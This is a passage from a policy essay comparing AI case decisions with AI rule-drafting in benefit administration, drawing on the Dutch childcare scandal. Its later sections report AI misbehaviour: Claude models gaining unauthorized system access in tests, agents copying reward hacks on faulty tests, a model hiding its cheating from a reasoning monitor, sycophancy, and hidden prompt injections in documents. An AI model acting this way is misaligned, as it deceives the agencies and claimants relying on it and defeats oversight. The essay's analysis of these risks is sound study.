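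A right to a human rule-maker would also have to belong to the public as a whole, since under *Bi-Metallic* people must rely on their power over those who make the rules. They keep that power if an official chooses the threshold and an AI writes the text, but they lose much of it if the official doesn't know there was a choice.

Coglianese's argument is stronger when lawmakers have already settled the values. If Congress asked for the brake standard that would prevent the most deaths at a fixed cost, and an AI reliably found better standards than engineers did, using the engineers' standard would lead to more deaths. An agency could reasonably adopt the AI's standard and take responsibility for it. The disability threshold is different because Congress has left the agency to decide how generous the scheme should be.

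## Can a mistake be undone?

An official who accepts responsibility for a mistake still has to correct it. Cancelling a wrong decision is often simple, but repairing the harm it caused can take years, and some harm is permanent no matter how much the government pays. Suppose the disability agency reverses a refusal after three years. It can immediately pay the claimant the $30,000 it owes her, but by then she may have spent her savings, moved in with relatives and put off an operation.

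Case decisions seem easier to undo than rules, because an agency can usually change one decision without affecting anyone else. That advantage shrinks when the agency has to find and change tens of thousands of decisions, as the Dutch government has been trying to do since 2020.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands introduced a benefit in 2005 to help parents pay for childcare, and put the tax office in charge of it. In 2013 the tax office adopted a "risk classification model", which scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned partly from experience and gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch citizenship. The tax office suspended payments to the parents it selected and investigated them. Its officials couldn't see why an application had received its score.

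Parents then had to prove that they were entitled to the money. When they asked which document was missing, the tax office often didn't answer. It could demand a large sum, payable immediately, over a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's share of the fees. The tax office also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible whether or not an accusation was correct.

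The demands were so large because the tax office took an all-or-nothing approach. In DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, gave the example that a parent who couldn't account for €10 might have to repay €10,000. Families fell into debt and lost their homes, couples divorced, and the authorities took some children into care. The scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the Dutch cabinet in January 2021.

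### What the algorithm did and what the law did

The tax office used the model to help choose whom to investigate, and the repayment rule determined how much an investigation could cost a family. If the office had kept the model but reclaimed only the amount in doubt, foreign parents would still have faced unfair checks, but a €10 error would have cost about €10. Without the model, the repayment rule would still have ruined families selected for investigation in other ways.

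Those other ways weren't fairer. According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the odds of being selected by the risk model in 2014 (the number selected divided by the number not selected) were 8.4 times as high for people of foreign descent as for everyone else. For the tax office's CAF anti-fraud investigations, which targeted whole groups of parents, the odds were 16.1 times as high. The gap might partly reflect differences in income or family size, but software clearly wasn't the only source of unequal treatment.

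It's less clear that the law required the repayment rule. Marseille argued that nothing obliged the tax office to demand everything back, or the courts to approve it. But the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the practice for years before reversing its position in October 2019. The all-or-nothing rule was therefore an interpretation of the law that officials applied to everyone and judges confirmed. The Venice Commission (2021), which advises European countries on constitutional law, concluded that the failings were systemic and involved all branches of government. Correcting the model alone would have left the all-or-nothing rule, the most destructive part of the system, in place.

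### Six years of repair

When the cabinet decided in 2020 to compensate the victims, it expected several thousand. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had registered and the government had recognized 43,753 as victims, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). The standard formula compensates material damage at 25% of the amount a parent lost and adds €500 for every half-year the problems lasted. Every recognized parent gets at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. Parents who suffered greater losses can claim more.

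| Part of the repair | Progress |
|---|---|
| Basic compensation for parents | 43,301 had received at least €30,000 by the end of 2025 |
| Payments of up to €10,000 to children | 115,368 of 122,715 known children had received one by the end of 2025 |
| Payments of €10,000 to former partners | 5,261 had received one by the end of 2025 |
| Objections to compensation decisions | The ministry had settled 11,200 of 19,903 by the end of 2025 |
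| Claims for extra damage | The main route was settling about 300 a month in September 2026 and needed to settle 675 |

The basic compensation had cost just over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to official answers to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The ministry's budget for the whole repair from 2020 to 2028 was €11.3 billion, or about €258,000 for each recognized parent. It also covers debts, children, extra damage, local support and a compensation office with almost 1,900 full-time staff. By October 2026 the budget was approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

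Palmen wants to finish by the end of 2027, but the figures for extra damage in Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) make that unlikely. If 675 settlements a month would be just enough to meet the deadline, roughly 10,000 claims remain, and at 300 a month they would last until mid-2029. Parents can get an offer within a month through a government website, but four in five choose a foundation that listens to their story and takes three times as long. Parents whom the tax office refused to believe may not want to deal with another government website. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government will probably miss the deadline and that, by Palmen's estimate, each year of delay costs about €200 million.

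Payments can't repair everything. *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (1848.nl, 2026), a government letter from September 2026, describes continuing efforts to help young people whom the authorities had removed from affected families. The state may also owe more than it planned. In a ruling published on November 25, 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. The following week, three members of parliament asked the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

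### Paying the wrong people

The repair may also have produced a mass error. Sources told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the recognized parents were not really victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The government had recognized them because it believed the tax office had stopped their benefits without sending a "stop letter", which would have given them a chance to respond.

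Officials warned from the start that records showed many of the letters had gone out, but senior officials and politicians assumed the records were incomplete and barred the compensation office from using them. Government auditors confirmed in early 2026 that the records were reliable. At €30,000 or more each, 20,000 mistaken awards would have cost at least €600 million. The ministry didn't deny the findings but said it couldn't give a number without reassessing every file.

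The Dutch government won't reclaim the compensation it wrongly paid to thousands of parents, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). That is understandable, since the scandal began when the tax office demanded money from parents. But the extra cases also delayed help for genuine victims.

An agency undoing a mass error can pay quickly on weak evidence, or it can investigate each case while victims wait. The Dutch government tried to do some of both. Its quick first check turned away about 14,740 parents whom the full assessment later recognized, a third of the total, though some of them may be among the disputed 20,000. The full assessments took until the end of 2025. Because so many payments were late, the government now owes interest on most of them, and the Ministry of Finance has prepared to partly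 automate decisions about that interest.

### Reopening old decisions

Even an agency that admits its model was wrong may not have to reopen the old cases. A claimant who doesn't appeal in time is normally bound by the decision. For example, the US Social Security Administration's rules for disability insurance let it reopen a decision for any reason within a year, and for "good cause" within four years. A change in how the agency interprets the law doesn't count as good cause. In *Califano v. Sanders* (1977), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review a refusal to reopen.

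Hidden policies are an important exception. In the early 1980s, people with mental illnesses in New York discovered that the agency had been refusing claims under an unpublished policy of presuming that they could work if their condition didn't match its official list of impairments. Many had missed the 60-day deadline for going to court. In *Bowen v. City of New York* (1986), the Supreme Court let them challenge the refusals anyway, because they couldn't have known about the policy in time. If a model refused claims because it gave no weight to claimants' bad days, those claimants could make the same argument about its de facto rule, but someone would first have to discover the rule and sue.

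AI makes it easier to find the people affected by a mistake. If a faulty model has refused 40,000 applications, an agency can run a corrected model on all of them in an afternoon, which is faster than a thousand officials could decide their old cases again. The agency can then list the applications that the corrected model would grant. If there are 5,000, officials can read those files first and leave the other 35,000 for later.

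Rerunning old cases through a corrected model works only if the files contain the right information. If the claim form never asked about bad days, many claimants won't have mentioned them, and the corrected model will refuse those claimants again. The agency would have to write to everyone it refused to get the missing information, and some will have moved or died. The Dutch compensation office still had about 360 unfinished assessments at the end of 2025, partly because it couldn't reach the parents.

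### Why not cancel everything?

A court that finds a model unlawful could cancel every decision the model made. Caputo warns that this could harm people the model treated correctly. A benefits system might have millions of recipients, many of them unaffected by the flaw. All of the recipients would have to wait while an overwhelmed agency decided their claims again.

In the disability scheme, cancelling everything would put 60,000 people's payments in doubt to help 4,000 with bad days. Suppose a careful new decision takes an official three hours, and the agency can find 100 officials, each working 1,800 hours a year.

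| What the court cancels | Claims to decide again | Time needed | People who might lose payments meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 100,000 | About 20 months | 60,000 |
| Every refusal | 40,000 | About 8 months | None |
| Refusals of people with bad days | 4,000 | Less than a month | None |

The narrowest remedy is best if the agency can reliably identify the 4,000. Otherwise, cancelling only the refusals adds seven months of work but takes nothing away from anyone. That wouldn't work if the agency were dividing a fixed sum, such as a research budget, because every new grant would have to come out of someone else's. The humanities grants were an easy case in this respect, since all the grantees wanted the government to reverse its cancellations.

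Caputo suggests that courts often send a case back to the agency while leaving existing decisions in force, which lawyers call remand without vacatur. The agency may be able to correct a procedural mistake, such as failing to document its tests of the model, without changing any result. If the model systematically refused eligible people, the court may need to cancel decisions. A court could also order a narrower change, such as having officials decide all claims involving bad days while the model handles the rest.

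Remand without vacatur also harms wrongly refused claimants, who stay unpaid while the agency works on its reply. A court could reduce this harm by setting a deadline, or by ordering temporary payments where the law allows them.

### Repealing a rule

Withdrawing a bad rule is harder for an agency than switching off a model. Repeal counts as rule-making, so it normally requires notice and comment and the reasoned explanation that the Supreme Court required in *State Farm*, the airbag case. These requirements protect people against hasty repeal of good rules, but they also make mistakes slower to correct.

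Some repeals can go faster. An agency may skip notice and comment if it has "good cause", such as an emergency, and the Act exempts benefit rules from the procedure. The disability agency might therefore repeal a mistaken walking threshold within weeks, unless another law or its own policy requires consultation. It would still need to give reasons that could hold up in court, which may be hard if an AI proposed the threshold and nobody at the agency knows why.

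People may also have relied on the old policy. *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned a program that let about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children stay and work. The Supreme Court ruled that the government had acted arbitrarily in trying to end the program, partly because it hadn't considered that people had started degrees, careers and businesses relying on it. The government could still end the program, but it had to weigh that reliance first.

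Mistakes in people's favor are particularly hard to undo because people come to rely on them. Suppose an AI-drafted disability rule wrongly sets the threshold at 300 meters instead of 200, and 5,000 extra people qualify. Some cut their working hours or turn down jobs because they expect the benefit to continue. Before restoring the 200-meter threshold, the agency should consider giving them notice or phasing out their payments. A mistaken threshold of 150 meters would be easier to correct, because few people make plans that depend on being refused.

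If someone sues, the court can vacate the rule, which usually restores the previous one, or leave the rule in force while the agency tries to fix it. Under *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), an influential appeals court decision, judges consider how serious the rule's defects are and how much disruption vacating it would cause. If the agency's only error was failing to answer a doctor's objection to the walking test, a court might leave the rule in place so that 60,000 people keep receiving payments.

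Repealing the rule doesn't automatically help the people it has already harmed. Under *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), an agency generally can't make a rule retroactive unless Congress has clearly allowed it. A new 200-meter threshold would therefore help future applicants, but people refused under the old one might still need the agency to reopen their cases. Undoing a bad rule can involve all the work of undoing bad case decisions, as well as the work of repealing the rule.

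### Which is faster to undo?

An agency can correct a model in a day by changing its instructions or switching back to an older version, though it should test the change first. This is faster than repealing a rule, but it can't happen until someone notices the problem.

Suppose the model's hidden policy on bad days causes 4,000 wrongful refusals a year. The agency discovers it after three years and fixes it the next day, but 12,000 people have already been refused. Now suppose the agency publishes the same policy as a rule. A charity objects immediately, and the agency repeals the rule after 18 months and 6,000 wrongful refusals. The rule took far longer to correct once the problem was noticed, but it did half as much harm. If the agency had tested the model every month, the hidden policy would have done less harm than the rule.

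A rule's text also helps identify the people it harmed. If the threshold was set at 150 meters when it should have been 200, the agency can search for refused claimants who could walk more than 150 meters but less than 200. The search will miss people who read the rule and never applied, because the agency has no files on them. A hidden policy is less likely to put people off applying, but the agency has to work out what the policy was before it can look for the people it harmed.

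### What remains afterwards

A mistake can be harder to reverse if the agency no longer has people who know how to do the work. The estimate of 20 months to redecide every disability claim assumed 100 officials. If the agency has kept only the ten who sign off the model's decisions, redeciding the claims would take more than 16 years. A judge who knows this will be reluctant to vacate the decisions or order the agency to stop using the model, so dismissing the experts makes the AI harder to remove, even if nobody intended that.

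The agency may not be able to hire replacements quickly. The Dutch compensation office struggled to recruit senior lawyers, and the Ministerie van Financiën reported that its efforts had little effect. The remaining staff may also lose skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctors found a growth fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterward. The study didn't assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else might explain part of the fall, and benefit decisions require different skills. But an agency could check for the same problem by having officials decide some claims without AI every month.

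If language models draft every rule for five years, the agency may also have few people left who can explain an old threshold or write a replacement. But it has more time to bring in outside experts than it would for case decisions, because the old rule can stay in force while they work, and 100,000 claimants can't wait that long.

An agency can also become dependent on the company that supplies its AI. Caputo warns that vendors may make switching expensive and resist audits to protect trade secrets. He recommends contracts that guarantee audit rights and let agencies change suppliers, and publicly built systems for some core functions. Dependence on a vendor is a worse problem for case decisions than for rule-making. Once an agency has adopted an AI-drafted rule, it owns the text and can apply it without the vendor. If a model has been deciding claims, the rules it follows in practice exist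 only in its behavior, and the agency may be unable to examine them after the vendor retires the model.

Later decisions may also rest on the original mistake. The Dutch tax office wrongly labelled some people who received housing, healthcare or child benefits as having acted with intent or gross negligence. Because of that label, officials refused them personal payment plans or wouldn't cooperate in restructuring their debts. About 4,800 people had received compensation for this by the end of 2025. Cancelling the label wouldn't have reversed those refusals, so someone had to trace them separately.

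Errors in rules spread similarly. If a housing program gives priority to anyone who meets the disability agency's definition, a mistaken 150-meter threshold will also push people down the housing list. These links are often easy to find because one law refers to another. Copies of an individual decision are harder to trace. For example, an agency might correct its model, pay the 4,000 claimants with bad days, and then train the next model on old files that still record them as correctly refused.

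## Which gives a biased, manipulated or misaligned AI more influence?

The calculations so far assume that errors are random, so a model that misreads files will wrongly pay some claimants and wrongly refuse others. But an AI can also consistently favor one outcome. Its training may have biased it, the user may want a particular answer, or an outsider may have tampered with what it reads. It may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

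A deliberate bias in a rule is worse than an accidental error of the same size because it is harder to notice. An accidental error can occur anywhere, including the sentence everyone reads first, but someone who wants to distort the rule will choose a place few people read closely, such as a definition on page 140.

### Many small openings or one large one

Suppose the disability model is slightly biased against people with chronic pain and approves 58% of their 20,000 claims a year instead of 60%. None of the 400 extra refusals would look odd, since the agency refuses 8,000 of these claims in a normal year. But the group's approval rate would rarely change by more than one percentage point between years by chance, so an analyst who compares the two years will see the drop. The analyst has to check the right group, though, and an agency that compares 1,000 groups and investigates every change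 large enough to occur by chance only one time in twenty will have about 50 false alarms.

Now suppose an AI drafts the eligibility rule, and the draft accepts a medical test only if the claimant took it "while receiving appropriate treatment". This sensible-sounding phrase would deny the benefit to 2,000 people a year who can't afford treatment, or 10,000 over five years. If twenty people read the draft and each has a 10% chance of spotting the problem, there is an 88% chance that at least one will, so the expected number of people harmed is about 1,200. The biased model that decides cases harms 400 people if an analyst catches the bias after a year, and 2,000 if nobody catches it for five.

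On these numbers, the answer depends on whether anyone checks the claims. The 88% is optimistic because it assumes the readers notice different things, and twenty lawyers who all skim the definitions may catch little more than one would.

### Political leanings

Most commercial language models give left-leaning answers on tests of political orientation, according to earlier studies cited in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026). Those tests are abstract, and a model that favors higher taxes in a quiz won't necessarily draft a generous walking test. The 2026 study tested six commercial models on real legislative work from the Romanian parliament. It concluded that made-up content was a greater risk than a stable ideological lean, and that the risk depended on the task and on how well the training data covered the subject. That puts small countries and obscure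 programs at greater risk, but officials can check a made-up fact more easily than a slant.

Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, offer a more realistic test than a quiz. They have models predict votes on matters a parliament has already voted on, then compare the predictions with how each party voted. A disability agency could run the same test on past amendments to its own statute before letting a model draft anything.

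An AI's political bias can affect rule-making more than decisions on individual claims. Drafting a rule involves political choices throughout, while deciding a claim involves them mainly where the rules leave gaps. Ascher writes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that past writing about a policy problem may shape what a model produces. If most of the literature on a benefit concerns fraud, a draft may concentrate on preventing fraud even though nobody asked for that.

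Officials have political views too, of course, but they don't all share the same ones.

### Agreement with the person asking

Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. They do this partly because developers train them on people's choices between pairs of answers. *PARROT* (2025) reports that Sharma and colleagues studied roughly 15,000 such comparisons and estimated that matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6%.

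Small changes in wording affect how much a model agrees. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models gave in to a wrong opinion more often when the prompt began "I believe" than when it began "They believe". Whether the user claimed to be an expert made no difference. But in *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), as researchers put more misleading authority in the documents, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 14.8% on legal questions and from 65.2% to 50.5% on medical questions. Larger models resisted less well than smaller ones. The models included Llama 3.1, which is far behind the best now available, so the percentages are probably out of date, but a more capable model won't necessarily solve the problem.

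In the disability scheme, the wording of the agency's question could bias every decision. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) describes an experiment in which 14 models judged the same content in response to a positively worded question and a negatively worded one. Some models were inconsistent up to 66% of the time, and they justified both answers. So an agency that asks "Is she able to walk 200 meters?" might refuse people it would have paid if it had asked "Is she unable to walk 200 meters?" The agency can check for this by asking the model both questions about 1,000 old files.

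Claimants may also benefit from sycophancy, though unequally. *DLawBench* (2026) tested models in simulated legal consultations and found that they could accept a client's version of events without checking it, then build legal support for it, sometimes by inventing that support. A claims model that treated a lawyer's letter the same way would favor claimants who can afford lawyers.

When an AI drafts a rule, the user is usually an official who wants a particular result. Ascher describes how a model can start treating a user's premises as established facts during a long conversation. If an official remarks early in the conversation that most claimants exaggerate their bad days, that assumption could end up in the rule's preamble, written as though the evidence supported it. Ascher suggests telling models to set out the main objections before they reach a conclusion, and repeating important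 questions with slightly different instructions. But he accepts that no prompt will stop staff under pressure from steering a model toward the answer they want.

The same thing can happen in statistical analysis. *Reporting Under Pressure* also cites a study that used 18 models to replicate 37 data-labeling tasks from published social science. Choices such as prompt wording changed the results enough to reverse statistical conclusions. An official who wanted evidence for a 150-meter threshold could keep rewording the prompt until the analysis supported it.

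A sycophantic AI gives influence to whoever writes its prompt. When the AI decides claims, the prompt is one set of instructions that the agency can test on thousands of files, but when it writes a rule, the prompt may be weeks of conversation that nobody else reads.

### Instructions hidden in documents

The medical reports that claimants send and the letters that commenters send can both contain text that a model reads but a person looking at the page doesn't see. *PhantomLint* (2025) found hidden instructions in real CVs, research papers and theses. Almost all the instructions in the CVs were to recommend hiring the candidate, or something similar.

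The evidence on whether hidden instructions work is mixed. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports a success rate of 98.6% across different models, but in its author's own test they had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested GPT-4o with a hidden request for a positive review, taken from real papers. The model still mentioned negatives, and it gave the papers high ratings even without the request, so the ratings can't be attributed to it. But *CrackedPDFs* (2026) cites other studies in which hidden text did change scores and decisions. These results depend on the model and the task, so a benefits agency would have to test its own system.

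Case decisions offer far more chances to manipulate the AI than rule-making does, because every claimant sends documents and could gain $10,000 a year. If 1,000 ineligible claimants try this and one in ten succeeds, the agency will wrongly pay $1 million a year. An extra 100 grants among 60,000 wouldn't be noticeable in the approval rate. To find them, the agency would have to inspect the files, comparing the text that reaches the model with what a person sees on the page.

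*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes converting every public grant application into a standard form before the model reads it, and scoring each one for signs of tampering. It describes this as only reducing the risk, because researchers haven't settled on a reliable defense.

One successful attempt to manipulate a rule might affect everyone the rule covers. For example, a company could submit a comment whose hidden text makes the AI's summary leave out objections to the company's product. The agency can limit this risk by having the model summarize each comment separately, so that one comment can't affect how the model reads the others. A rival company could also discover the hidden text by searching the published comments, whereas nobody outside the agency can search claimants' medical files for similar text.

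### Aims that nobody intended

Misalignment is harder to test for, because nobody intended it and there may be no prompt or document that reveals it. The clearest recent examples come from computer security rather than government. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet.

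Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), written before the company had found the fourth case, blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A claims model with the second alignment problem might clear a backlog by refusing every incomplete file.

Anthropic's search for such incidents shows what an agency could and couldn't find in its own records. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts missed some that turned out to matter. The company then scanned 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. An agency could search the records of 100,000 claims, but Anthropic was looking for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, while a model that gives too little weight to fatigue would leave only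 ordinary refusals, with no such sign to search for.

In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) writes that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehavior from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs. This is more reassuring about break-ins than about slanted definitions, which an AI doesn't need to hide.

Outside experts can't yet rule out misalignment either. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's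 internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing.

A benefits agency that rents a model will probably see less than METR did, so it can't expect to verify the model's aims, though it can still test the model's decisions. The review concerns catastrophes, not benefit claims, and it doesn't show that Claude is misaligned. But its main reason for reassurance is that the model is too limited to cause a catastrophe, and this doesn't carry over to public administration, because such a model can still easily write a slanted definition.

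### When one agent copies another

A large claims office might run hundreds of AI agents that can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how improper shortcuts spread in such groups. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents were instructed to leave the tests alone and report a task they couldn't complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test anyway.

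| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

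These figures come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so small differences between them mean little. The main result is that an automatic "accepted" label made copying much more common, and later correction only partly undid this.

In a claims office, an AI agent might record that it had checked a medical report when it hadn't, much as Colorado's caseworkers entered fictitious data to get past their software. If the system marks the claim as complete, other agents that can read it may also start recording checks they haven't made. The agency could stop agents from seeing each other's files, but it would lose a way of keeping decisions consistent.

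Vaid's results don't show how often this would happen with benefits, because every task was a programming problem and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When agents had already seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. The rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with the first one's notes, and it was 32% without any earlier exposure. An agency that starts a new session for every claim should therefore be less exposed to this problem.

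Shortcuts are less likely to spread in rule-making, since it needs fewer AI agents and people read the drafts. But agencies reuse old text, so if officials accept a preamble that misdescribes its evidence, later drafts could copy the method from a document that looks officially approved.

### Are the operators the main danger?

Some writers think that worrying about an AI's aims distracts from the people who use it. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to oppress and hurt others. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls talk of "rogue" agents an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. He points out that OpenAI seems to have known about one incident involving its agents for months without disclosing it. A critic quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says Anthropic told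 Congress that its own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked this back.

The record of government failures mostly supports this view. People decided to average incomes in Australia and to treat silence as fraud in Michigan, and a DOGE employee chose what to ask ChatGPT about the humanities grants. All three failures have been explained without assuming that an AI was misaligned.

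If operators are the main danger, letting AI decide claims gives them more hidden influence than letting it write rules. A minister who secretly wanted to refuse more claims used to need the cooperation of a thousand officials, any of whom might object or call a journalist. If one model decides every claim, adding a single sentence to its instructions could be enough. A minister who wants a stricter rule still has to publish it, even if an AI drafts it.

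A claimant couldn't tell whether a refusal came from a minister's secret instruction or a fault in training, but regular tests on invented claims could reveal both problems. An agency can therefore start testing before it decides which danger is greater.

### Letting AI help govern AI

The same choice arises when governments and companies decide how to control AI itself. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues for delegating some of this work to AI within limits taken from administrative law. Congress already relies on agencies that know more than it does and may drift from their purpose. It limits this risk by giving them narrow tasks and clear principles, and the law requires them to give reasons for their decisions and hear from the public. Caputo would treat AI similarly, and suggests that people might need to design critical risk thresholds themselves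 or closely supervise any AI that does.

One such threshold determines when a company must thoroughly evaluate a system's dangers. Under Caputo's proposal, an AI could do the technical research and suggest where to set the threshold, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the suggestion. An AI could have more freedom to assign the testers who probe a system for weaknesses, provided it explains its choices and people approve any huge shift.

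Some evidence suggests that AI can do the technical part well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults in models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues consider this work comparatively safe to automate because each fix is scored on a benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person.

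That depends on the benchmark. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has taught models to game such tests. Gaming is a less likely explanation here, because the agents' methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used during development. But how much risk the public should accept is a value choice, like the 150-meter threshold, that no benchmark can settle. This is the best reason for Caputo's human approval.

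Approving the threshold isn't enough, though. The threshold is a rule, and someone still has to make the case decision about whether a particular model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily judge for themselves. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for a related study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

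Caputo hopes that people could eventually learn more about an AI's decisions by monitoring its written reasoning than they can learn about a human agency's. This works only if the written reasoning reflects how the AI actually decides. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers rewarded a model for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid the cheating.

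Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. If Claude points out a gap in the argument, people can check whether the gap is real, but they learn much less from Claude's approval, because a misaligned model might approve the argument too.

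## What safeguards does the law require, and what others have been proposed?

Lawmakers have written many safeguards for AI that decides cases but almost none for AI that drafts rules. This is partly because data protection law exists to protect individuals. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A government can make exceptions by passing a law with suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter for health data, which a disability scheme needs.

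After the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, heavy reliance on a computer's output can be enough for Article 22 to apply, even though the word "solely" seems to exempt decisions that an official signs. An agency whose officials almost never change the computer's result, like Poland's job centers, would struggle to show that the officials were really deciding.

Britain has loosened its version of the rule. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that a law that took effect on February 5, 2026 replaced the general ban with permission subject to safeguards. The safeguards apply only when a significant decision about a person is made without meaningful human involvement, according to *Automated decision making*, a summary of draft guidance by the law firm Wiggin. Strict limits remain for sensitive data, so a disability agency would gain less from the change than most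 agencies. The law firm Hogan Lovells doesn't expect the EU to follow Britain.

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including its use by public authorities to assess who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Suppliers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027. The delay gives a committee time to write technical standards, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

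The list also includes AI that helps judges interpret and apply the law, but not AI that helps officials write it. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote, so it wouldn't have covered Robodebt's formula. Article 22 applies to automation of any kind, including such software.

Of the AI Act's provisions, those on transparency come closest to covering rule-making. An organization that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An agency whose officials review and sign an AI-drafted rule would probably qualify for this exception, so it wouldn't have to tell readers that AI had drafted the rule. The Act's general provisions began to apply in August 2026, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline*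 (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank.

### Germany, Canada and the United States

Germany's federal administrative procedure law has allowed fully automated decisions since 2017, but only where another law permits them and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgment. For example, software could calculate a standard fee but not decide whether to waive it where the law says the agency "may" do so.

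This bar is narrower than it sounds. German courts assume that most unclear legal terms have one right meaning, which judges can determine for themselves. A word like "reliably" might therefore not count as leaving discretion, in which case the bar wouldn't stop a model from deciding what it means. Social benefits also come under a separate provision, which allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. The agency must still consider important facts that a claimant reports and the automated process would miss, which could help someone who writes about her bad days.

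An agency can also get around a bar on automating discretion by writing a more detailed rule. If the rule specifies exactly when to waive a fee, no discretion remains and software may apply it. The agency then makes the hard choice when it writes the rule, and laws on automated decisions don't apply to that step. Australia's new disability insurance law takes this approach openly by requiring published criteria.

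Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019, requires federal departments to grade each system by how serious and how reversible its effects are. A questionnaire places the system on one of four levels, ranging from brief, reversible effects to permanent ones. Systems on the two lower levels may decide by themselves, but a person must make the final decision when a system is on either of the upper two. The department must also publish the assessment and explain decisions to the people affected. A model that decides disability claims belongs on one of the upper two levels if a wrong refusal can cause someone to lose their home.

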